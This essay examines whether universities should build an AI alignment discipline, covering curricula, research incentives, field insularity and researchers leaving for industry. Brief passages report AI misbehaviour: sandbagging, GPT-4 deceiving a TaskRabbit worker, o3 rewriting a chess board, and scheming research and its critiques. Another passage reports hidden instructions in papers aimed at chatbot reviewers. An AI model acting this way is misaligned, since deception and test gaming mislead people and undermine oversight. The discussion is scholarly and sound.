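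Professional guidelines have had little visible effect on this variety. A joint committee of computing societies revises its model computer science curriculum about once a decade. The committee gave AI none of the core hours in 2013 and 12 of 270 in 2023. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university adopting the guidelines in full. An alignment curriculum revised on the same schedule would be out of date for most of each decade.

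### Which topics would last

The two textbooks and BlueDot's course overlap less than one might expect. The judgements about each topic in the last column of this table do not come from the sources.

| Topic | Hendrycks | AI Safety Atlas | BlueDot's course | Likely to last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How models learn | Chapter | Chapter on capabilities | Two-hour preparatory course | Principles yes, model designs no |
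| Safety engineering | Chapter | No separate chapter | Not a main topic | Yes |
| Incentives and game theory | Chapter | No separate chapter | Not a main topic | Yes |
| Ethics and welfare | Chapter | No separate chapter | Not a main topic | Yes |
| Governance | Chapter | Chapter | Not a main topic | Problems yes, current rules no |
| Evaluations | No separate section | Chapter | Main topic | Methods yes, particular tests no |
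| Interpretability | Part of the section on monitoring | Technical chapters | Main topic | Mostly tied to current models |
| Overseeing very capable systems | No separate section | Technical chapters | Main topic | Problem yes, techniques uncertain |

BlueDot's course is the most closely tied to current models, which suits people who want a job within months. Hendrycks's book should stay useful longest, but a student who read only that would be poorly prepared to run an experiment on a model. None of the three has a chapter or main unit on experimental method, optimisation or the mathematics of learning, perhaps because readers can learn these elsewhere.

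Learning theory is a good example of a topic that lasts. Gergely and Kōshin's *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course* offered alignment researchers six weeks of mathematics, including "probably approximately correct" learning, which concerns how many examples a learner needs before its error is probably small. Leslie Valiant introduced this theory in 1984, and its theorems remain true whatever model is current. But classical learning theory explains little about why very large neural networks perform so well on examples they have never seen, so its durability alone doesn't justify giving it half a degree.

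Many topics include both material that dates quickly and material that lasts. Any list of tests for dangerous capabilities will date quickly, but *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), on evaluations, also covers two problems that will probably outlast the tests: proving that a model lacks a capability, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. A lecturer could build a course around these problems and change the examples each year.

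Statisticians are having a similar argument about their subject. In *AI Education in Higher Education* (2025), the Columbia statistician Tian Zheng asks whether the core of statistics is its techniques or its way of thinking about uncertainty, now that software can do much of the calculation students once practised. For alignment, a way of thinking is the safer core, since most of the present techniques are only a few years old.

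### A possible degree

An alignment degree would work better as a master's than as a bachelor's, because students need to learn machine learning first. The Computing Research Association's *CRA Summit Report on AI Undergraduate and Graduate Education and Research* (Tadimalla, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives early results for 113 American universities. Students needed an average of 4.2 semesters before they could take a machine learning course, mostly because of mathematics and programming prerequisites. At some universities, they couldn't take an AI course until the end of their final year.

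Florida already has a master's in AI systems, which offers a convenient template. University of Florida's *Degree Requirements* lists 30 credits, made up of 18 for core courses, 9 for electives and 3 for a final project. A degree meant to produce researchers needs a bigger project than that. The sketch below keeps the total at 30 credits and spreads them over two years:

| Part | Credits | When to revise it | Who could teach it |
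|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, statistics and experimental design | 3 | Rarely | Statisticians |
| Machine learning, optimisation and learning theory | 3 | Every few years | Machine learning professors |
| Incentives and strategic behaviour | 3 | Rarely | Economists |
| Safety engineering and computer security | 3 | Every few years | Engineers and security researchers |
| Rival accounts of the alignment problem | 3 | Every two or three years | Alignment researchers and philosophers |
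| Two seminars on current methods | 6 | Every year | A professor with visiting researchers |
| Replication laboratory | 3 | Every year | A professor with doctoral students |
| Thesis | 6 | New topic for each student | Individual supervisors |

Existing departments could teach the first four courses, so a university might be able to start with one or two new posts in alignment. The seminars are the hardest part to staff. Harvard's course relied heavily on guest lecturers. Barak is unusually well connected, but the head teaching assistant thought a similar course could work with less famous guests. Zheng argues that professors often develop expertise in a new area by teaching it. A machine learning professor could share a seminar with a visiting researcher for a year or two and then take it over.

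In the laboratory, students might take a published method for detecting when a model is lying. They would reproduce the main result on the original model, then change the model, the prompts and the data until the method stopped working. Harvard's head teaching assistant thought academics were well placed to do this, because many safety papers amount to trying something once and reporting that it worked. The exercise would teach students experimental method and help researchers learn which results to trust.

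Marking this work has become harder. At Harvard, recreating a paper's main figure was hard for students and easy for staff to check, but the head teaching assistant foresaw that AI tools might make the task too easy. By late 2026, AI agents can do much of the coding, so examiners would probably have to question students in person about why a result changed and which experiment they would run next.

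The university should also approve the seminars under broad titles, so that a lecturer can replace the readings without going back to a committee. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) reports that faculty in Bangladesh tried to revise their computing syllabuses, but slow bureaucracy and rivalry between departments kept old topics in place. The details are specific to Bangladesh, but professors in most countries dislike losing a course they have taught for years. A department could reduce the problem by having each seminar expire after three years unless someone argued again for keeping it.

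### Whether to agree on a curriculum yet

With a standard curriculum, employers could assume that every graduate knew certain things, and a university with no alignment researchers could still teach a decent course. Muzny and colleagues similarly say that graduates of AI majors with many compulsory AI courses have a more consistent background, while those who chose more electives can specialise. A shared syllabus would also help students see how separate lines of research fit together, which the Atlas gives as one of the reasons it was written.

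Alignment teachers don't yet divide the subject in the same way. MAIA's curriculum separates outer alignment (whether the goal developers specify is the one they want) from inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that goal). Hendrycks divides the safety of a single system into monitoring, robustness, alignment and wider uses of AI for safety. BlueDot organizes the subject by technique. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a scheme closer to ordinary engineering, which starts with specifying what a system is for, then moves to building it and verifying that it works as specified.

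Differences like these partly reflect different views about what is likely to go wrong with AI, so they may matter more than differences in the order chemistry textbooks cover their topics. Suppose every degree taught the split between outer and inner alignment, and researchers later found that real failures rarely fall into just one category. People who had learned the split as students would by then be marking exams, reviewing papers and interviewing job candidates, and some of them would treat anyone who rejected it as confused.

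The research itself gives little reason to hurry. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a draft of the Atlas's chapter on strategies, begins by admitting that nobody yet knows how to make AI development generally safe. Its author had seen no major breakthroughs in alignment over the previous year and surveyed many approaches instead of defending one.

A standard syllabus would also give a lot of influence to whoever wrote it. One reader of the Harvard post worried that Barak's closeness to OpenAI would lead the course to neglect objections to building self-improving AI. Another trusted Barak to handle this fairly and worried more that computer science departments rarely hire the people most concerned about AI risk, so those people don't get to teach. The 21 students who answered a survey also expressed, as a group, a fairly strong wish for more time to question guest speakers and challenge contested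 claims. A few thought that recording nearly every session had made discussion less candid.

Both sides can get much of what they want if universities standardise the tools and leave the theories open. Hardly anyone in the field would object to compulsory statistics, machine learning and experimental design, which are also the subjects employers can test most easily. For alignment itself, departments could agree on a list of problems that students should understand, such as reward hacking and sandbagging, without agreeing on how to classify or solve them. Accreditation should wait because it is hard to revise.

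The harm from a mistaken curriculum depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2032, only a few small classes will have graduated, and most graduates will have learned as much from their first employer as from their lecturers. Over several decades, a bad framework could do far more damage, but the field would also have far longer to notice it. A long horizon is therefore a stronger reason to make courses easy to revise than to spend years getting the first version right.

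### A separate degree or a specialism

A computer science department can add alignment as a specialism much sooner than it can open a new degree. Muzny and colleagues found that specialisms, called concentrations in the United States, were the most common type of AI programme, with 118 against 73 majors. They suggest this is because a specialism fits inside an existing degree and meets fewer administrative barriers. A specialism is also safer for students, because they will still have a widely recognised computer science degree if alignment jobs become scarce.

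The main drawback of teaching alignment as a specialism within computer science is that computer scientists would decide what to leave out. Their students already have a crowded timetable, and game theory or the philosophy of rival goals would be easy to cut. A specialism may also consist entirely of courses the department already taught. A separate degree gives a university a reason to hire someone specifically for alignment, because it can't keep admitting students to a subject nobody on its staff can teach.

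Florida's certificates are a compromise between the two. In principle, a computer science student could take only the three technical courses, while a master's student could add the other certificates and the project. If few people enrolled, the university could drop the master's and keep the courses. For a university with one or two alignment researchers, starting with a certificate seems better than waiting until it can staff a full degree. A bachelor's degree in alignment can wait much longer, since most of its first two years would be mathematics and programming that other departments already teach.

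## Would universities do good alignment research?

Anyone who taught these courses would probably spend at least as much time on research as on teaching. Several people in the field doubt that this research would be very useful, because they think universities reward the wrong projects and lack the computing power needed for useful work.

### The pull towards small problems

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for AI safety to become a respected academic field. A commenter called Simon replied bluntly that academics have to publish papers, so they will pick quick problems that they can study on current models and avoid uncertain work on the core difficulties. Simon thought that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in ten.

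Suppose a doctoral student finds a change in training that stops a small model from cheating on programming tests. She can publish that result within a year. A more important question is whether the change would still work on a model capable enough to detect when people are checking its behavior, but she could spend three years on that question and finish with nothing a conference would accept.

Safety papers at AI conferences cluster around a few topics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which mainly studied how safety research treats harm to Black communities, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model classed 2,182 as safety papers. Of these, 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities,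 biological risks, or ways to keep control of a model that might be misaligned.

Silva is too harsh in treating those 28 papers as all the research on catastrophic risk. Another 113 were about scalable oversight, meaning how people can supervise systems that outperform them, and 37 were about the theory of agents. Adding these brings the total to 178, or 8%. The language model also assigned each paper a single main topic, so a paper that used interpretability to detect deception might count only as interpretability. Because company researchers wrote some of the papers, the figures are better evidence of what conferences accept than of what professors choose to study. The figures still fit Simon's argument, since professors need to publish at those conferences for their careers.

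The post's author replied that researchers can at least measure their progress on a well-defined problem. The author preferred this to a field that can't measure its progress, even if some researchers would aim at the wrong target. Another commenter, Lukas, doubted that anyone could simplify the alignment problem usefully yet. In a field without agreed foundations, working out which small problems are worth solving may be the hardest part.

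The commenters also disagreed about universities' record. One commenter, Steven, pointed out that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, had come from Chris Olah's teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. The author answered that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating which input features led to a model's decision. Both examples are fair, but they do little to settle the disagreement.

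### Slow reviews and small computers

Peer review takes months, and its quality is suffering. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. The organisers of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, condemned the practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from chatbots. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel they "can't be standing around writing."

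Computing power is a bigger obstacle. Less than a decade ago, a professor could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that academic computer science isn't structured to support work on that scale. A professor therefore can't retrain such a model to test whether a different method would have made it safer.

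David Krueger, the Montreal professor, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. This is only partly true, because some company employees have little more access than academics do, and researchers can download some models and examine every number inside them. But if a behaviour appears only in the newest closed models, outsiders may have to wait months to study it.

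Steven also worried about endowed professorships, because he expected universities to take the money, let their professors continue their existing work, and add "AGI safety" to press releases. He preferred grants for a particular professor's project, which a donor can judge on its merits.

Endowing an alignment chair could easily fail to add any alignment research. If a university already pays someone $200,000 a year to study robustness, it could give that person the new chair and move the $200,000 to another department. The donor would have paid only for a new title. A donor can reduce this risk by insisting on an extra post, an open search and a promise that the department won't cut another job to make room. But no contract can control what a tenured professor studies twenty years later, and that freedom is much of what makes tenure valuable.

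### What companies are less likely to do

The main argument for universities is that academics have more freedom to publish unwelcome results. A tenured professor who finds that a popular safety method fails can publish that finding. By contrast, a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through research before publication. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to get through. The former employee also said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous account of one company, but any firm that sells a product has a reason to behave this way.

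Universities can also wait longer for results, whereas companies have been steering interpretability research towards uses on current models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, that his team now looks for safety problems it can test on today's models. The publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

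Interpretability researchers at Anthropic increasingly apply their methods to real models too, partly to make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. For example, they have trained the company's model Claude to translate the numbers it computes with into readable sentences.

This is a sensible priority for a company that expects very capable systems soon, but it would be an odd one for a whole field to copy. A doctoral student has several years, so she could work towards a full explanation of how a model works. She wouldn't need the newest model for much of this work, because nobody can fully explain the older ones yet.

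But a full explanation is a very ambitious goal, and working in a university won't make it easier. A professor with ten students could spend a decade on it and fail, or succeed only after transformative AI had arrived.

### How insular the field is

Universities might also expose alignment research to people who don't already agree with it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the ethnography mentioned earlier, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues also examined the AI safety community's career advice and research papers. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read the forums, take a job at an AI company on the community's advice and judge her work by the papers members post.

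Ahmed told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. His fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. The professors thought of the money as an ordinary grant, she said, and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Working at a university therefore doesn't guarantee distance from the community's funders.

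The study gives a convincing account of how ideas circulate, but it can't show that they are wrong, since a close-knit group may have noticed something before everyone else. The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work, so critics of an insular field can end up reviewing each other too. The editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had discouraged several contributors from naming power or sounding negative about their own research communities. If so, academic reviewers can also discourage unwelcome findings.

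*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that insularity has harmed the research. It compares work on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from his chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One sequence of 16 signs was a repeated demand for an orange. Funders abandoned the research after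 Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues saw four similar weaknesses in the work on scheming:

1. Many claims rested on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 got a worker from the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to be blind. Reports seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing.
2. Studies often lacked a proper comparison. In one on sandbagging, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That may show only that models follow instructions.
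3. Researchers had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They often gave a model two conflicting goals inside a menacing story. A model that wavered between recommending two desserts would be doing much the same thing, and nobody would worry.
4. Researchers described the results in terms of what models wanted or understood, which the experiments hadn't established.

The critics accepted some of the evidence, such as OpenAI's o3 model trying to rewrite the board position in 74% of its games against a strong chess program, which is hard to explain as a mistake. They also didn't claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models. They criticized experiments published by mid-2025, and better evidence could address their criticism.

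None of the main studies cited appears to have been through peer review. The researchers behind them were mostly a small, overlapping group who already believed that very capable AI might arrive soon, so they may have been too ready to see what they feared.

The comparison is a good argument for outside criticism, but a weaker one for universities. Most of the ape-language researchers were academics, and the Gardners had published in *Science*. Peer reviewers didn't catch the problem, but Terrace did, because he kept complete records and was willing to report that he had been wrong. The modern critics wrote as staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, although Summerfield is also a professor at Oxford. He is a cognitive scientist, and researchers in his field have long seen people read too much into what animals do.

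Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI, complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so tend to "rediscover" existing methods. This is plausible, because people who learn a subject from recent forum posts won't know what others tried ten years earlier. But the article doesn't name a rediscovered method, so readers can't judge from it how much work the newcomers duplicated.

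Dan Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, gives some reason to doubt that grantmakers were responsible. It counts only about $1 million in grants for interpretability and calculates that the topic gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as this sum would predict. The $1 million probably leaves out interpretability work funded through general grants, and it doesn't include Anthropic's own spending.

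Academics can follow fashion too. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked that everyone had a reason to take up mechanistic interpretability, because students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was free pizza.

### What speed and openness are worth

People inside the community have a good reply to some of this. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-natured arguments within days of a new result, which rarely happens in academic journals. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to work with people he already knew, because he didn't have to vet them. Even Summerfield and colleagues praised the field's high standards for releasing code and data. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an academic review, acknowledged that such reviews can miss this work.

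The field's funding has also become less concentrated. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere joined a field that had relied almost entirely on one donor.

Open discussion is probably better than peer review at finding bugs in code, but it is worse at finding an assumption that everyone in the discussion shares. Admirers of Washoe, the chimpanzee taught to sign, shared such an assumption. A psychologist who has never read LessWrong may notice at once that an experiment has no control group, but she is unlikely to come across the experiment unless someone in her building is running it.

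### Whether new rules could replace universities

Some of these problems may be easier to fix than by building a new discipline. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. Alignment researchers have to show that a system won't misbehave even when someone is trying to make it, whereas most AI researchers try to show what a system can do. A system that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still fail in the one case that matters.

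Under the code, researchers would publish their plans before an experiment, release their source code and data, report failures as well as successes, and keep a list of what they still don't know. The requirements would be stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses, while someone claiming that a method makes models less deceptive would need an independent team to replicate the result or try to break it. Authors would also have to disclose any access to models that outsiders don't have.

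Navaie checked ten alignment papers to assess current practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person coded this small sample, so the results are only a rough guide. A second audit, of eight influential papers, is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but Navaie's table gives three of the four groups an average of 0.75 or 1 out of 2. Only the scores for full reporting and tracking uncertainty were zero in all four groups.

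A company that adopted the code alone would spend time and money that its rivals could save. Navaie therefore wants conferences to make following it a condition of acceptance, regulators to build it into their standards, and funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important results. The UK's Alignment Project has £27 million, so it would set aside £1.35 million to £2.7 million, or three to six average-sized grants.

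None of this strictly requires universities. A government institute published the ape comparison, and a nonprofit could take a grant to challenge someone else's result. But people who check others' work need to be able to make enemies without risking their livelihoods. A nonprofit may depend on the same few funders who paid for the work it is criticising, and a company has little reason to spend its researchers' time on a rival's paper. A tenured professor is safer than either and has students who need practice. Barak's Harvard students recreated published safety papers for a midterm at a cost of about $50 a group.

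Universities aren't well suited to this work either, because hiring committees usually prefer new discoveries to careful checks of old ones. The norms could start without professors, but would probably weaken over time unless some people could make a career of enforcing them.

### Whether safety research makes AI more capable

Publishing safety research openly also has a drawback, since companies can use it to build stronger systems. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop it so that models would do what people wanted, but it also made chatbots far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times its size without this training.

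A new discipline could make this worse. Professors publish nearly everything, and many of their students will take jobs building AI. If a university group found a better way to make models follow instructions, every AI company would soon have it.

On the other hand, companies already have strong commercial reasons to develop such methods, so academics might speed up the next one by only a few months, though nobody has measured this. The objection applies to some topics much more than others. A better training method improves the product directly, but companies have less commercial reason to develop tests that expose deception, which mostly reveal faults in the product, and less still to prove that some kind of oversight can't work.

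Navaie's code has a procedure for results that are risky to publish, though it is mainly about misuse and trade secrets. Authors could remove the sensitive parts, share them only with approved outsiders or delay their release. A committee with at least one independent member would decide and record its reasons. Universities have run ethics boards for decades and could run such a committee. Secrecy would be hardest on students, who need published work to get a job.

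### Which work belongs in a university

The judgements in this table follow from these arguments and do not come from any one source.

| Kind of work | Suits a university? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and attacking published safety results | Yes | It is cheap, needs independence and trains students |
| Theory of agents, learning and oversight | Yes | It needs time more than computing power |
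| Explaining in full how a model works | Mostly | Researchers can use downloadable models, and companies are turning to quicker work |
| Experiments on scheming | With partners | Psychologists and statisticians know how to design them, but only companies have the newest models |
| Testing a model just before release | Rarely | The company decides who gets access, and the work may take only weeks |
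| New training methods for the largest models | No | It needs vast computing power and may make AI more capable |
| Monitoring models in everyday use | No | It depends on a company's own systems and quick responses |

This is a narrower role than replacing the company teams. Universities could do it with a few dozen professors and fairly ordinary computers.

Universities are best suited to theoretical work on agents and to replications, but their publication incentives discourage both. Silva found only 37 papers mainly about the theory of agents in six years of conferences, and replications rarely win anyone a job. A department that wants this work would have to change what it rewards. It could tell candidates before they apply that a convincing refutation will count as much towards tenure as a new method, and then find outside referees who agree.

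## Can universities keep alignment researchers whom companies want to hire?

A department that hired an alignment researcher would have to compete for her with companies that pay more and own the newest models. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Universities have been losing AI researchers to industry for two decades, although the number they employ has also grown in that time.

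### Who leaves

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They linked publication records to government records of jobs and pay, so they could track people who stopped publishing. They counted someone as an AI researcher if she published most often on AI or a neighbouring field such as data science.

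The share of these researchers working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. About 2.2% of those in universities left each year around 2010, and 3.4% left in 2021. That year, 6.6% of university researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of older ones. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, so at most 30% had returned to universities.

The sixfold difference between the age groups probably exaggerates how often young professors leave. The data include doctoral students with paid university jobs, so a student who graduates and joins a company counts as a departure. The data also count every employer outside higher education as "industry", including hospitals and nonprofits. But the data end the year before ChatGPT appeared, and companies have bid much harder for AI researchers since then.

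Top researchers' pay has risen much faster in industry than at universities. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1% of researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while at universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Most researchers who left universities for industry gained much less than the gap at the top. Three years after the move, their pay had risen by about 63% relative to that of researchers who had moved between universities. Companies also outbid universities for new computer security PhDs in the 1990s, but the field still grew as a university subject.

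Universities employed about 3,800 of the researchers in the sample in the early 2000s and about 12,000 around 2020. Their share still fell because industry employment grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500.

New AI PhDs have also shifted toward industry. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that 40.9% went into industry and 41.6% into academia in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20% into academia. The earlier calculations assumed that one doctoral student in five would become a professor of alignment. That assumption looks optimistic if only one in five takes any university job and some of those jobs are temporary.

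Publishing well can make a student more likely to leave for a company, because companies read the same papers that hiring committees do. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years.

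### The departures of 2026

The Atlantic counted more than 80 current or former professors at just four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿. Several more left in 2026, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which summarises a list compiled by The Information. Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who works on making machine learning trustworthy, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta in July. Rahul Jain went to Google DeepMind in March, on leave from the University of Southern California.

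Companies are also hiring people who study AI's effects on society. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and that Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, has said she worries about losing faculty to companies that offer computing power, data and the prospect of valuable shares (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

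Jones, Korinek, Imas and Tsimerman are formally on leave, so they could return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his own colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

A professor's leave can be worse for her department than her resignation. She keeps her post while she is away, so the department can usually hire only temporary cover instead of trying to replace her. An alignment group with one professor could spend two years unable to admit doctoral students and then find that she isn't coming back.

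### How the losses add up

When a professor leaves for a company, the university loses her research, her students need a new supervisor, and there may be nobody else who can teach her course. The next hiring committee also loses the member best able to judge a candidate in alignment. Gonzalez describes a cycle in which academics learn from industry and bring that experience back to the classroom, and he doubts it will continue if so few return.

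To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 100 alignment professors start work at the same time. As before, each takes on one new doctoral student every other year, students who become professors do so eight years after enrolling, and no one retires. Each year a fixed share of professors leave permanently, but the students they have already enrolled still finish. The departure rates come from Akcigit and colleagues.

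| Share of professors who leave each year | Professors after 20 years if one student in five becomes one | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 169 |
| 1.1%, the rate for researchers aged 40 and over | 208 | 141 |
| 3.4%, the rate for all researchers | 149 | 96 |
| 6.6%, the rate for researchers under 40 | 94 | 57 |

In the middle column, raising the departure rate from 1.1% to 6.6% leaves the field with 114 fewer professors. Only about 55 of them are founders who left. The other 59 are successors who also left or who had no one to train them.

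How often alignment professors leave is unknown. Established professors probably leave less often than the 6.6% suggests, because that figure includes graduating students. But alignment is one of the subjects companies most want to hire in, and most of the first people hired into new posts would be young, which could raise the rate. If 3.4% left each year and one student in ten became a professor, the field would be slightly smaller after 20 years than when it began, unless it kept recruiting from other subjects.

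### What alignment gains when professors leave

Alignment can benefit when a researcher leaves a university for a company. Tsimerman won his medal for mathematics, so his move gave alignment a researcher it might otherwise never have had. Someone who develops a safety method inside a company may also see it applied to a model that millions of people use, whereas a professor has to persuade the company to try it. Companies that build very capable systems also need employees who know how to make them safe.

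Some research is also much easier inside a company. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* gives several examples, including testing new models for specific dangers and building deliberately flawed models to test safety techniques on. When Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind, she said that frontier safety research required data, computing power and a budget, according to 爱范儿.

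Companies have far more resources for AI research than universities do. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. It also reports that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, the same amount that Google spent on DeepMind alone.

But other researchers learn less from people who have moved to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after the move, these researchers published almost two-thirds fewer papers relative to those who changed universities. Their patents rose about sixfold, though from an average of only 0.06 a year. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year. Some of the unpublished work may still help a company make its own models safer,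 but other companies can't adopt safety methods they don't know about.

Companies can also stop former academics from publishing. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that several of them had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them release. He didn't name the firms. Carson now chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of other AI companies, so he has no obvious reason to make the industry look bad.

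### Why some stay

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) explain why they turned down the kind of AI lab job that friends and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas had taken. They worry that knowledge of advanced AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies, which they call the "Silicon Tower", and that society will lack the expertise to govern what those companies build. They also point out that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. The drawback of their choice is that an academic who stays to advise the public knows less about the newest systems than one who leaves.

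Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, has promised never to work for a big technology company. He told Tiku that the mere possibility of a company job can narrow what academics study and recommend, and that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. If he is right, companies influence university research even when nobody leaves. A public promise like Casper's addresses this directly, but few young researchers without a secure post could risk making one. Even Casper would accept company money that reached him through a third party, because federal funding is uncertain.

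In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work on deep learning. He accepted that employees have access to information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He invited the researchers to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

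Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in the outcome. His argument is also stronger for people whose work mostly helps a company sell its models than for people who can block a dangerous release. His appeal might not help universities either. A researcher who left Anthropic for LawZero would no longer answer to shareholders, but she wouldn't supervise doctoral students unless she also held a university post.

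### What might keep them

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often allowed joint appointments, in which established academics kept a part-time university post so they could still teach and train graduate students, according to Fortune (2025). Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held a second job outside universities in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. Both figures are probably too low, because the records omit most consulting. The figures also don't show whether a second job helps academics stay or is a step toward leaving.

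A joint appointment makes most sense for a professor who would otherwise leave the university. The university could require her to work on campus at least two days a week and keep supervising her students, and it could limit full-time leave to a year or two. It could also ask the company to pay for another permanent post in the same subject. She would be less independent than a full-time professor, so she shouldn't be the only alignment researcher in the department.

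Dragan and Gonzalez both cite resources, so more computing power might keep some people in universities even without higher pay. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing may matter as much as ordinary research subsidies, but they didn't test this. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). No government is likely to match that, but none has to, because much alignment research can use open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. A professor whose work depends on the latest models would still have a reason to leave.

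*Access to company models.* Letting outsiders study unreleased models would address that reason more directly, and would cost far less than building rival ones. Companies would worry about security and bad publicity. They could let professors work on the company's own machines, but the agreement would have to bar the company from vetoing publication to avoid the problem Carson describes. The agreement should also last as long as a doctorate, since a student can't build a thesis on access that a company might withdraw after a year. No one has tested whether better access would persuade many professors to stay.

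Universities can't match what companies pay the most sought-after researchers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). One year of that would be more than twice the gift that funds Binghamton's centre. Even on the 2021 figures, raising one professor's pay from the threshold of the academic top 1% to the threshold of the industry top 1% would cost about $1.55 million a year. At an annual payout of 4%, that would require an endowment of almost $39 million, which could instead fund six posts costing $250,000 a year each.

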